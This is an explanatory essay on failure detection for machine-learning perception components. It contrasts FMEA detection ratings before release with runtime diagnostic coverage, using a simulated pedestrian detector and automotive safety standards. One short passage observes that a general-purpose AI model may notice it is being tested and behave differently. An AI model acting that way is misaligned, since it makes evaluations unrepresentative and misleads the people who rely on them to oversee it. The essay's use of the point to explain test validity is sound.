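# Design-time detection and runtime diagnostic coverage for machine-learning failures

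## Faults, failures and the two points at which they can be caught

In safety engineering, *detection* can mean two things. During development, engineers test or analyse a product to find ways it can fail. While customers use the product, a built-in check detects a failure as it happens and raises an alarm. Evidence of the first kind of detection does not establish the second, or vice versa. A car maker may have tested a component so thoroughly that it knows every common weakness, yet the car may have no check that detects when one of those weaknesses appears on the road. The distinction matters particularly for components that learn their behaviour from data, such as neural networks, because a network can give a wrong answer while every part of it works as built.

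### A pedestrian detector and an emergency brake

One example is a car with a forward-facing camera and an automatic emergency brake. A neural network, a program trained on example images instead of written as rules by hand, outputs a box around each pedestrian in the camera images, with a confidence score. If a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, the braking function stops the car.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a research system of this kind in full. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle. A radar tracks objects ahead, and software computes the time to collision. When that time falls below four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to the network, which classifies the object as a pedestrian or not. If the network detects a pedestrian and two further checks agree,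 the car brakes at full power. The camera supplies ten images per second. The operating conditions, meaning the situations the system has to handle, are deliberately easy: a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, one pedestrian at most, and a top speed of 70 km/h. At that speed the car covers about 78 metres in four seconds.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. The system may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. A design that brakes whenever detection is uncertain therefore reduces the first hazard but increases the second.

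### Fault, error, failure

A *fault* is a defect or abnormal condition, such as a damaged memory cell that holds one of the network's weights (the numbers learned in training). An *error* is the wrong internal state or value that the fault produces, such as a distorted intermediate result. A *failure* is the loss of the required function that can follow, such as when the detector outputs no box for a pedestrian in plain view. A *failure mode* is a particular way a component fails. The detector's failure modes include "pedestrian present but not reported" and "pedestrian reported but not present".

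This chain comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which stresses that it often stops before a failure occurs. A fault can lie dormant until a particular input activates it, and a wrong value may disappear before anything uses it. SMIRK's requirements allow for this. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image. A single miss is tolerable because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later.

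What counts as a failure also depends on where one draws the system boundary. Avižienis and colleagues treat a component's failure as a fault in the larger system that contains it. A missing box is a failure of the detector but a fault for the braking function, which fails only if the car does not brake when it should.

Other sources use these words differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows a software vocabulary in which the error comes first, often as a human mistake, and the fault is its manifestation in the software. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, describes a *fault* (2015) as an inability to perform as required that results from a failure, so the failure comes first. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508, in the definition reproduced by the OPC Foundation, defines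 a fault as an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a unit's capability to perform its function, which is close to the sense above. Anyone who compares safety analyses from different industries has to check which order each one uses.

Some failures are easy to notice. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review on autonomous machines, gives the examples of a program that crashes, a sensor that disconnects and a controller that returns an error. In a *silent failure*, by contrast, the output is wrong but looks normal and carries no error signal. The software for perception, planning and control keeps running on false assumptions.

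A missed pedestrian is about as silent as a failure can be. On an empty road the correct output is an empty list of boxes, and when the detector misses the only pedestrian in view, the output is the same empty list. Confidence scores help less than one might hope. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that neural networks can deliver wrong outputs with high confidence, and a pedestrian without a box has no score in the final output at all. (In the older vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, "silent failure" means that a component delivers nothing whatsoever. Their term for a failure without a warning is "unsignaled".)

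### Where a wrong output comes from

The same empty list can have three quite different origins, and the origin decides which remedy will work.

Hardware can break at random, as when radiation flips a bit in memory or a connection wears out. Nobody can predict when this will happen in a given car, but as Khlaaf notes, engineers have measured failure rates for such parts. Those rates are the basis for *diagnostic coverage*, the share of the dangerous failure rate that checks detect during operation.

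Systematic faults are mistakes in the code, the data or the training. Khlaaf's example from ordinary software is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. For learned components, *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) also names flawed algorithms, model design and poor data, and adds that such faults can stay hidden for some time because other mechanisms compensate for them. A systematic fault is present in every car that carries the software, and it remains until someone changes the design, even if the computer is replaced with an identical one.

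ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the car industry's main safety standard, known as ISO 26262, covers random hardware failures and systematic failures, but not a model that works exactly as its developers built it and is still not good enough. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers that case as a functional insufficiency, which may lie in the specification or in the performance. SMIRK illustrates both. Its requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so the detector does not have to find a person lying on the road; in real traffic that would be an insufficient specification. The requirements also allow a false negative rate of up to 7% within 50 metres. A detector that misses 6% of pedestrians at that range has a performance insufficiency, even though it meets this requirement and has no broken part or coding mistake.

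The line between a systematic fault and insufficient performance is not always sharp. Ferreira and colleagues mention a pedestrian detector trained in summer that later encounters people in winter clothes. If it misses them, the driver cannot tell which of three causes is responsible. If the data requirements called for winter clothing and the team forgot it, that is a systematic fault. If nobody thought of winter, the specification was insufficient. If the training images included plenty of winter coats and the network still misses some of them, its performance is insufficient.

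ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, all three origins of failure, in AI elements. It adapts the rules of ISO 26262 for malfunctions and those of ISO 21448 for insufficiencies. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that the AI model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while the complete vehicle function and its conventional parts stay under ISO 26262. A company that builds the pedestrian detector therefore works with several standards at once, each of which defines the cause of a wrong output differently.

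### Before release and in operation

*Verification* is the check, usually by testing, that a product meets its requirements. It comes before *release*, the decision that the product has passed its acceptance tests and may go to customers. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) uses a table to list failure modes, their causes and effects, and the controls against them. It also rates how likely the planned verification is to reveal each failure mode.

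Khlaaf considers FMEA unsuitable for AI because it was developed for hardware whose parts fail at random and because it misses behaviour that emerges only in the whole system. This is a good objection to estimating a neural network's failure rate from an FMEA table, but a weaker one to using the table as an inventory. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses it roughly this way, connecting each failure mode to typical causes, observable signals and engineering controls.

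After release, a *runtime monitor* checks a component's inputs, internal state or outputs during operation and can raise an alarm. The alarm should lead to a *safe state*, an operating mode without unreasonable risk, which need not be a standstill. ISO 26262 gives a simple hardware example in which two sensors measure the same temperature. If their readings differ by 5 °C or more, the system treats this as a fault and switches to a safe state. This comparison cannot detect a fault that makes both sensors drift together.

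A monitor may also cover one failure mode and miss another. SMIRK's "safety cage" includes a second network that tests whether a camera image resembles the training data. The cage runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian, so it can prevent ghost braking but cannot catch a missed pedestrian. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) proposes a monitor for cases where an object detector misses a person.

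Verification examines a type of failure across many cases. Borg and colleagues generated 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, varying the figure's appearance, starting position, direction of movement and walking speed. They reserved three of the eight figures, which accounted for 1,848 scenarios, for verification, so those figures had no influence on training. A team can use such a collection to measure rates, such as how often the detector misses a child who crosses from the left at 40 metres. A monitor on the road has to assess one instance, and the rate is of little use there. Knowing that a detector misses 5% of pedestrians does not reveal whether the current image, in which it detected none, is one of the misses.

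Before release, testers can also usually compare the network's output with a known right answer, called a *label*. The simulator stored a record of which pixels in each image belonged to the pedestrian, and the detector was scored by comparing its boxes with that record. Labels have limits because people make mistakes when they label real photographs, and they can't label situations that no one has thought to collect. A car in traffic has no labels at all. A reliable independent source for the position of every pedestrian could supply them, but a car with such a source would have little need for the network.

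Monitors therefore rely on substitutes for the right answer. SMIRK's cage checks whether the input resembles the training data. The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) checks continuity over time, raising an alarm if a nearby pedestrian it has been tracking disappears from the output without leaving the monitored area. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose network, to look for disagreement in meaning even where the detector's internal values appear normal. None of these signals directly measures whether the output is wrong. As Ferreira and colleagues observe, an unfamiliar image can be harmless and a familiar one can still lead to a wrong output. The continuity check also misses any pedestrian the detector never found. A person who later reviews the recording may supply the missing label, which helps improve the next version of the software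 but comes too late to protect that pedestrian.

The time available differs just as much. A development team that finds a weakness in testing has weeks to study it, and can delay the release if it needs longer. On the road, SMIRK's threshold leaves four seconds, or about 40 images, before the collision, and the car must also brake within that time. If the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car, a monitor may have only a fraction of a second. Safety engineers call this limit the *fault tolerant time interval*, the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. A monitor that waits for several images before raising an alarm will raise fewer false alarms, but the wait uses up part of that interval.

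Before release, the team can change the product, either by adding images of the situations that went badly and retraining the network, or by restricting the operating conditions so that those situations no longer occur. In operation, the car can only react by braking, slowing down, warning the driver or switching to another function. Avižienis and colleagues call changing the product fault removal and reacting in operation fault tolerance. A successful reaction protects the people present, but the weakness remains in every car with the same software. A later update may remove it, but Avižienis and colleagues count such maintenance as development, and the new version of the network also needs verification.

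## Detection before release: the FMEA rating and what tests can reveal

Most versions of the FMEA table have an entry for detection. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), better known as MIL-STD-1629A, uses this entry for detection in service. It defines the "failure detection method" as the means by which an operator notices that the failure has occurred. Analysts record a warning light or buzzer, an automatic sensor, an instrument reading, some other sign, or "none".

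If nothing alerts the operator, the failure counts as undetectable, and analysts must work out the effect of a second failure that occurs while the first is still hidden. The standard does not apply to software, but its categories fit the pedestrian detector fairly well. When the network misses a pedestrian, the driver sees what the standard calls a normal indication, the same as when everything works. An analyst following the standard would write "none" and then consider the missed pedestrian together with, for example, a driver who is looking elsewhere.

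Tests have their own place in MIL-STD-1629A. For critical items, the final report has to describe the tests and inspections that would detect the failure mode and, in a separate entry, how the operator detects it. So engineers already used the verb in both senses in 1980, but neither kind of detection earned a score. Analysts ranked failure modes by severity and probability alone. Where they had failure rates for the parts, they calculated a criticality number:

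C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the part's failure rate, α the fraction of that rate due to this failure mode, β the probability that the failure mode has the stated effect, and t the operating time. Two failure modes with the same four values get the same number, even if one sets off an alarm and the other goes unnoticed.

In the car industry, "detection" came to mean finding a problem before release rather than after it. Chrysler, Ford and General Motors issued a joint FMEA manual for their suppliers in 1993. Its fourth edition is *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2008), from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a trade body. Johnson's *FMECA* draws on AIAG material to sort the controls in such an analysis. Some prevent the cause of a failure or make it rarer. Others detect the cause and lead to a correction, or detect the failure mode before the product reaches the customer,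 who may be the next station on the assembly line or the eventual driver. *Product Quality Improvement*, an Indian engineering course from NPTEL, similarly defines the detection score as the ability of a design control to find a cause or failure mode before the component goes to the next or end user. Under this definition, a dashboard warning doesn't count as detection, because the customer already has the car when it lights up.

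A likely reason for the change is that parts manufacturers fill in the table. A company that makes brake hoses decides which tests a hose has to pass before it ships, but it has little influence on what the driver will notice years later.

Some scales still use the older meaning of detection, which is detection in service. Accendo Reliability (2018) gives a 10 to failures that can't be detected in use and lower scores to those that periodic tests can detect, especially tests that run while the equipment is online. In *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, a 1 means almost certain detection and automatic prevention before a dangerous situation arises, while a 7 means that people often notice the failure only after a near miss. A pedestrian detector with excellent tests before release but no runtime monitor could get a 3 on the car industry's scale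 and a 10 on either of these. Anyone who reuses a detection score from another analysis needs to know which scale it came from. The current automotive handbook avoids the confusion by giving detection in customer operation a separate score, the monitoring rating M.

### The detection rating

The detection rating, D, runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). AIAG and the German Association of the Automotive Industry, VDA, published the current version in their joint *FMEA Handbook* in 2019, and SAE International (2021) revised the criteria in its own FMEA standard, which takes over content from the handbook. The reasoning behind the scale is easiest to see in a nonbinding committee draft, VDA QMC's *FMEA Alignment VDA and AIAG* (2018), from VDA's quality management centre. The draft's extract for design FMEA gives eight of the ten levels:

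| D | Test method | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No test, or a test that cannot reveal the failure | |
| 9 | A general test, not designed for this failure mode or its cause | |
| 8 | A new procedure, uncertain or with little experience behind it | After technical release, before production launch |
| 7 | A modified procedure with the same weaknesses | After technical release, before production launch |
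| 4 | A proven procedure, but a new usage profile | Before technical release |
| 3 | A proven procedure and the same usage profile as the previous product | Before technical release |
| 2 | Simulation that closely matches operating conditions, plus physical tests with high confidence; both reveal causes | Before technical release |
| 1 | Detection of causes that earlier work has already validated | |

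The scale combines how likely the test is to reveal the failure, how much experience engineers have with the method, and whether the result comes early enough to change the design. A method can rate well on one of these and poorly on another. In the first printing of the 2019 handbook, D = 7 meant a proven method used so late in development that a failed test might delay production. The Japanese Standards Association's *AIAG & VDA FMEA ハンドブック 初版 正誤票* (2020) replaces this with a new and unproven method used early enough to modify the production tools. A neural network needs no production tools such as moulds or presses, so for the pedestrian detector the sensible equivalent is whether enough time remains to retrain and retest the network.

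Quality Magazine works through a rating for a mechanical part and shows how much judgement goes into it. The part has to resist impacts from the road, and the planned control is a road durability test. The test matches real impacts well and includes the worst ones the part will meet. The thickness of the tested sample is known, but it is not the minimum that the specification allows, so a thinner part that also meets the specification might break where the sample survived. A test of the pedestrian detector can easily have the same weakness if a team reproduces difficult light and heavy rain perfectly but uses only adult pedestrians of average height.

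D rates the planned test, not its result. A detector can have a D of 3 for a failure mode and still fail the test badly, because a good D means that the test should reveal the weakness if it exists. Passing the test can instead affect the occurrence rating, which scores how often the cause of the failure is likely to arise. According to a note in the corrected handbook, which the Japanese Standards Association reproduces, validation can lower that rating.

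Process FMEA, which deals with manufacturing, has a separate detection scale. Factory inspection can find a misaligned camera or a corrupted copy of the software, but not a weakness that the network acquired in training, because a correct copy contains the same weakness as the original.

### Why Action Priority replaced the product of the scores

For a long time companies multiplied D by the ratings for severity (S) and occurrence (O). The product, called the *risk priority number*, lies between 1 and 1,000, and companies treated problems with higher numbers as more urgent.

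In *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, a 2019 presentation for AIAG, Gray objects that multiplying the S, O and D scores gives them equal weight. Gray's example is a product of 80, which 21 combinations of scores produce, including two for failures that clearly differ in urgency. One is S = 10, O = 8 and D = 1, a frequent and life-threatening failure that the tests are almost sure to reveal. The other is S = 4, O = 5 and D = 4, a flaw in appearance or sound that most customers would find unacceptable.

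The product can also hide a disagreement about the facts. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores in a radiation oncology clinic* compares published expert scores with the clinic's own records. For inaccurate outlines of organs on treatment plans, the records gave 10 for both occurrence and detection, while the experts gave 5 and 6. The clinic had counted every trivial slip, and its typical severity was around 2 instead of the experts' 6.2. The two products are 200 and 186, so a reader who saw only those would conclude that the clinic and the experts agreed.

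AIAG's 2008 manual already advised companies not to use the risk priority number as their main measure of risk, and it discouraged fixed thresholds, such as requiring action for everything above 100. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains that suppliers serving both European and North American manufacturers had to rate their products on two different sets of tables. To fix this, AIAG and VDA set out to align the tables and ended up revising much of the method.

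*Action Priority*, a table that assigns High, Medium or Low to every combination of the three scores, replaced the product. According to Gray, it gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection. In the 2018 draft, three combinations with the same product, 80, have different priorities. S = 10, O = 8, D = 1 is High; S = 5, O = 4, D = 4 is Medium; and S = 4, O = 5, D = 4 is Low.

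For a pedestrian detector, a missed pedestrian has a severity of 10, since the draft reserves that score for effects on safe operation or on people's health. Occurrence also starts high, because the draft gives a 10 to new technology without operating experience and to operating conditions that "vary widely and cannot be reliably predicted", which fairly describes city traffic. Under this ordering, a severity of 9 or 10 and an occurrence of 6 or above make the priority High whatever the value of D, so the company has to make the failure rarer before better tests can lower the priority. If occurrence falls to 4 or 5, detection begins to affect the priority, but every D from 7 to 10 still gives High, so the table doesn't distinguish between having no test and having a modified test that isn't fully trusted.

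A High rating requires the team to find a way to improve its prevention or detection controls, or to justify in writing why the existing ones are adequate. It does not require the company to stop the release. VDA QMC stresses that the three levels rank the need for action, not the risk itself.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure

The D scale was developed for parts whose failure modes engineers mostly know in advance. Tests of a learned component have to find failure modes that nobody has predicted, and simple probability shows what a given number of tests can reveal.

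Suppose the detector fails in a particular way in a share p of the situations it meets on the road. The network itself need not be random, since a typical detector gives the same output whenever it receives the same image. The chance lies in which situation comes next. If testers pick one situation at random, they fail to see the weakness with probability 1 − p. If they pick n situations independently, they fail to see it every time with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

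1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of situations with the failure (p) | Chance of seeing it in 30,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 26% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3% | about 3,000,000 |

A team that runs 30,000 tests will probably find a weakness that affects one situation in 10,000, but will almost certainly miss one that affects one in a million. The rarer weakness still matters once enough cars are on the road. If 100,000 cars each meet ten pedestrians a day, they have a million encounters a day, and a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day.

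The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a team runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the team can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. This confidence level means that if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, a campaign of this size would finish without a failure at most 5% of the time. To support a limit of one in a million, the team would need three million tests without a failure.

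Both results assume that testers recognise a failure when it happens. If annotators also missed half of the pedestrians that the network missed, half of the failures would count as correct. This would halve the effective p and double the number of tests needed. It could easily happen with small, dark or partly hidden figures, which are hard for both people and networks to detect.

### Consecutive images and unrepresentative samples

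Thirty thousand tests, at one image each, amount to only 50 minutes of output from a camera that supplies ten images per second, like the one in SMIRK, the simulated braking system of Borg and colleagues.

Those images are not independent tests. Images taken a tenth of a second apart show the same pedestrian in the same coat and light, against the same wall. If the network recognises the pedestrian in one image, it will very probably do so in the next, so the second image adds little information. Suppose the car had a pedestrian in front of it for the entire 50 minutes, and each encounter lasted four seconds. The recording would contain 750 encounters of 40 images each. If the images within an encounter are nearly identical, the useful value of n is closer to 750 than to 30,000. A recording without failures would then support a limit of 3/750, or 1 in 250, instead of 1 in 10,000. Even 750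 is too high if all the encounters took place in one town on one sunny afternoon.

Statisticians have a standard correction for such groups. With m images per encounter and a correlation ρ between their results, the effective number of tests is roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 40 and ρ = 0.9, the 30,000 images provide about as much information as 830 independent ones. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes more generally that dependence in streaming data undermines statistical methods that treat observations as interchangeable.

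Treating images as independent also makes a long run of misses look far less likely than it is. If a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in single images and the misses are independent, it will miss the same person five times in a row with probability 0.05^5, or about 3 in 10 million. But if the misses happen because a person's coat blends into the background, one miss makes the next four very likely, and the probability of five misses could be close to 5%. SMIRK's developers partly avoided this mistake by writing a requirement for sequences of five images as well as for single images.

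Synthetic scenarios have a similar problem. Borg and colleagues set aside 1,848 scenarios for verification, and if the detector had passed them all, the formula would give a limit of about 1 in 600. But only three simulated figures appear in those scenarios, so although the scenarios may sample walking speeds and starting positions well, they include only three examples of what people look like. If the network had trouble with one in ten people because of their appearance, three figures drawn at random would have only a 27% chance of including such a person.

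The test sample also has to match the conditions of operation. A detector's overall miss rate is an average over conditions, weighted by how often each condition occurs. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. In a test set with 95% daytime images, its overall miss rate is 1.45%. If 30% of the pedestrians that the cars meet are out at night, the same network's miss rate on the road is 3.7%, more than two and a half times as high. If the test set contains no images from some condition, the formulas provide no limit for that condition, however large n is.

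### Finding a failure mode, estimating its rate and removing it

Engineers may test to discover that a failure mode exists, to measure how often it occurs, or to confirm that they have removed it. These purposes need different tests, and the FMEA detection rating (D) covers only discovery.

Testers need only one clear example to discover a failure mode, and they are more likely to find one if they deliberately create difficult situations. They can darken the images, hide the pedestrian's legs behind a parked car or choose clothes that match the background. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, this corresponds to accelerated testing, in which engineers traditionally wear out parts faster than normal use would. If a weakness affects one in a million ordinary situations but one in a hundred difficult ones, 300 tests in difficult situations give a 95% chance of finding it. However, the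 results no longer show how often the failure occurs in traffic, so a 1% miss rate in these tests cannot be judged good or bad without knowing how common such situations are.

To measure a failure rate, the team needs many failures and a representative sample, or at least reliable weights for each condition. The standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so 100 observed failures give an estimate accurate to within about 20% at 95% confidence. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, observing that many takes about a million independent tests, compared with 30,000 for a good chance of seeing the failure at least once.

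Removing the failure mode is even harder. An engineer who thickens a conventional part, such as a bracket, can work out which other properties the change affects. But a neural network uses the same weights for every image, so if a team adds pictures of people in winter coats and retrains it, the new weights also change its response to children, cyclists and empty roads. Suppose the old version missed 50 out of 1,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 40. The new version could have corrected 30 of the old misses while missing 20 people whom the old one detected.

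Earlier test results are much weaker evidence after retraining, because a clean record over 30,000 tests was evidence about the old weights. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* classes retraining as a repair and considers test evidence expired once the model changes, so the team has to retest the affected parts. In a neural network, it is hard to be sure that retraining has left any part unaffected. The team can still run the new version on all the old labelled images and check every case in which the answer changed, but images used in the retraining can no longer serve as a test. The rest also become less trustworthy each time the team uses their results to choose between versions, since the chosen version may simply suit those particular images.

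Finding and fixing failures one at a time can also do little to reduce the overall failure rate. Suppose a detector has 1,000 separate failure modes, each occurring in one situation out of a million. Together they cause a failure in one situation out of 1,000. A campaign of 30,000 independent tests would then produce about 30 failures, nearly all from different failure modes. If the team repaired every one perfectly and introduced no new weaknesses, about 970 failure modes would remain, and the overall failure rate would fall by only about 3%. In a detector with only a few common failure modes, the same campaign would remove most of the risk. The team can partly tell which case it faces by checking whether new tests keep revealing the same failures or different ones.

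### Test scores that mislead

A model with a high average score can still be undependable. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* treats average benchmark accuracy as a measure of capability, which does not establish that a system will perform a task correctly every time. Suppose two models each answer 97% of questions correctly on a single try, and each question is then asked five times. If the first model's errors are independent across tries, it will answer only about 86% of the questions correctly on all five. If the second model always fails on the same questions, it will answer 97% correctly on all five.

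The paper recommends reporting the share of cases in which all of several tries succeed. For a detector that always gives the same output for the same image, the tries could be close variants of a scene, since repeating the identical image would add no information. A tester could shift the pedestrian by half a metre and change the brightness slightly, then count only the scenes in which the detector finds the person every time.

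A general-purpose AI model, such as a chatbot, may also pick up signs that someone is testing it. If it behaves differently as a result, its test results do not represent its behaviour in ordinary use. This concern does not apply to a network that only draws boxes around pedestrians.

### What detection rating a learned component should get

The wording of the scale is a good reason to give learned components a poor D by default. In the 2018 draft, a general test not designed for the failure mode in question earns a 9. Measuring average accuracy over a large collection of images is such a test. The collection may include a few people in wheelchairs, but a 4% miss rate across all people does not show whether the network recognises them. A 1 or 2 requires tests that reveal causes. When a network with millions of weights overlooks a pedestrian, engineers can see the failure but can rarely identify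 which weights caused it. The middle of the scale requires a proven procedure, and few procedures for neural networks have a long record of predicting what happens in traffic.

Against this, some methods do target particular failure modes, and a blanket 9 or 10 would give a team no credit for using them.

Scenario tests are the most obvious example of tests designed for a specific failure mode. If the failure mode is "misses a child who crosses from the left at 40 metres in daylight", a team can generate hundreds of such crossings and vary everything else. With enough experience of using the test, a detection rating of 4 or even 3 seems defensible, but only if the simulation matches the conditions in which the system will operate. SMIRK operates only in a simulator, so simulated pedestrians are the ones its detector has to recognise. For a car on public roads, the team first has to show that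 the detector's misses in simulation resemble its misses on real video.

Formal verification uses proof instead of sampling. For a given image and a limit on how much each pixel may change, a program can sometimes prove that no permitted change makes the network lose the pedestrian. The proof covers every image within the limit, far more than anyone could test individually, so the formula for rare failures is not needed. This is strong evidence about the failure mode "loses a pedestrian because of slight sensor noise". The proof does not cover a different pedestrian, or the same one after a turn of the head, because those images differ by more than slight changes in pixel values. Nobody has a mathematical definition of all images that contain a pedestrian, so the program cannot prove that the network detects pedestrians in general. The calculations also become much harder as networks grow.

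Fault injection works well for hardware faults. Engineers deliberately flip bits in the memory that holds the weights and check whether the boxes disappear. A network with seven million 32-bit weights has 224 million such bits, too many to test each one on every image. However, the engineers have a complete list of the bits and can sample from it randomly and independently. The assumptions behind the 3/n limit, which are doubtful for road video, therefore hold quite well for the choice of bits, although the team still needs a representative set of images. This means the team can achieve a good D for "damaged weight causes a missed pedestrian". That rating does not carry over to a failure mode that comes from the training data, because flipping bits cannot reveal that the data lacks winter coats.

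The objections to a blanket rating hold for failure modes that a team has named and for which it has a suitable test. A single D for "the neural network" is too coarse to be useful, whether it is high or low. The default still makes sense for failure modes that nobody has named, and in an open environment such as city traffic these may include some of the most dangerous. A table that contains only named failure modes with good ratings can look reassuring because the others are missing. A more complete table would keep an entry for "misses a pedestrian for a reason not listed above" and give it a D of 9 or 10. With a severity of 10, that entry would remain at High priority under the 2018 draft even if its occurrence were only 4 or 5, and the team would have to add a control or explain in writing why it had not.

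## Diagnostic coverage as defined for hardware

The detection rating D applies to tests before release. For checks that run in the finished product, the usual measure is *diagnostic coverage* (DC), which engineers calculate from the failure rates of electronic parts. IEC 61508 defines it as the fraction of dangerous failures that automatic online tests detect. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) repeats this definition and gives the formula:

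DC = λ_DD / λ_D

Here λ_DD is the rate of dangerous failures that the tests detect, and λ_D is the rate of all dangerous failures. A failure is dangerous if it stops a safety function from working when it is needed, or makes it less likely to work.

Suppose the computer that runs the pedestrian detector has 100 dangerous hardware failures per billion hours of operation. Engineers write this as 100 FIT, short for "failures in time". If diagnostics detect 90 of them, coverage is 90%. The rate of undetected dangerous failures, which Schneider Electric writes as λ_D × (1 − DC), is 10 FIT.

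In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day, 10 FIT means one undetected dangerous failure about every three years. Without diagnostics there would be three or four a year. The one-in-a-million misses in the earlier fleet example happen about once a day. λ_D doesn't include them because they come from the model rather than broken hardware, and raising coverage to 99% would not prevent any of them.

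The definition assumes constant failure rates. This is reasonable for bit flips caused by radiation, which are about as likely in one hour as in the next. The assumption is much less suitable for parts that wear out, and for mechanical parts IEC points to the Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate can change with age.

Diagnostic coverage also depends on which failures count as dangerous. IEC 61508 divides hardware failures into dangerous and safe ones, and each group into detected and undetected. In *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) apply these groups to oil and gas installations, where a false alarm that shuts down production is a "safe" failure. They point out that restarting the process is also hazardous.

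The label "safe" fits ghost braking badly, because ghost braking can kill. Suppose an emergency-braking computer has 100 FIT of failures that prevent braking, and diagnostics detect 90% of them. It also has 100 FIT of failures that cause ghost braking, and diagnostics detect half of those. If both kinds count as dangerous, diagnostics detect 140 of 200 FIT, and coverage falls from 90% to 70%.

### The 60, 90 and 99% classes

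IEC 61508 uses three classes of diagnostic coverage: low (60%), medium (90%) and high (99%). Of 100 dangerous failures, 40 go undetected at low coverage, 10 at medium and 1 at high.

In the final draft of the standard's first hardware part, IEC (1999) links each class to the kinds of fault that a diagnostic must find. For the working memory that holds a network's weights, a claim of 60% requires finding bits or address lines that are stuck at 0 or 1. For 90%, the diagnostic must also find broken and short-circuited lines and, in all but very small memory chips, bits that have flipped without lasting damage. For 99%, it must also find memory cells that disturb each other and data that comes from the wrong address.

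Coverage also affects how much redundancy a system needs. In IEC 61508, this depends on the *safe failure fraction*, the share of failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected. If the computer in the first example, with its 90% coverage, also had 100 FIT of safe failures, its safe failure fraction would be (100 + 90) / 200, or 95%.

Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, explains how the standard uses safe failure fraction to limit where complex devices can be used. Such devices include programmable controllers and would include a computer running a neural network. The standard has four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the most demanding. A single complex device with a safe failure fraction below 60% cannot be used at any level. From 60 to 90% it can reach level 1, from 90 to 99% level 2, and above 99% level 3. Lundteigen calls such limits "brake pads" against optimistic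 failure rates, which can make a design look more reliable on paper than it is.

### The definition and targets in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles but defines diagnostic coverage in different words. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* defines it as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that safety mechanisms have "detected or controlled".

Memory with an error-correcting code shows what this wording includes. A common type of code repairs one flipped bit in a memory word, but can only report the error if two bits flip. The repaired bit counts as controlled, even if the memory never reports the repair to the rest of the car. The double flip counts as detected, even though the wrong value remains. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine, 2016) uses the stricter wording "detected and mitigated",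 under which the double flip counts only if the system also responds to it, for example by loading a clean copy of the weights.

In the article's example from electric power steering, a circuit that drives the steering motor can fail and turn the wheels without a command from the driver, at an estimated rate of 28 FIT. A check compares the motor current with what the controller requested and cuts the power if the current is implausibly high. With 90% coverage, 2.8 FIT remain as *residual faults*, which the check cannot catch even when it works perfectly. The other 25.2 FIT can still cause harm if the check itself has broken, for example because its relay is stuck. The 90% figure doesn't account for a broken check, so engineers have to analyse that separately.

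How good the hardware has to be depends on its *automotive safety integrity level*, which ISO defines on a scale from A, the least stringent, to D, the most stringent. One of the requirements is the *single-point fault metric*. A single-point fault leads directly to a violation of a safety goal and has no safety mechanism against it. *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* gives the formula in this form:

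single-point fault metric = 1 − Σ(λ_SPF + λ_RF) / Σλ

λ_SPF is the rate of single-point faults, λ_RF the rate of residual faults and λ the rate of all faults in the safety-related hardware. The table combines the targets listed in *SG- Safety Goal* with In Compliance Magazine's limits on the total rate at which random hardware failures may cause a hazard.

| Integrity level | Single-point fault metric | Limit on hazardous hardware failures |
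|---|---|---|
| A | no target | no requirement |
| B | above 90% | 100 FIT (recommended) |
| C | above 97% | 100 FIT |
| D | above 99% | 10 FIT |

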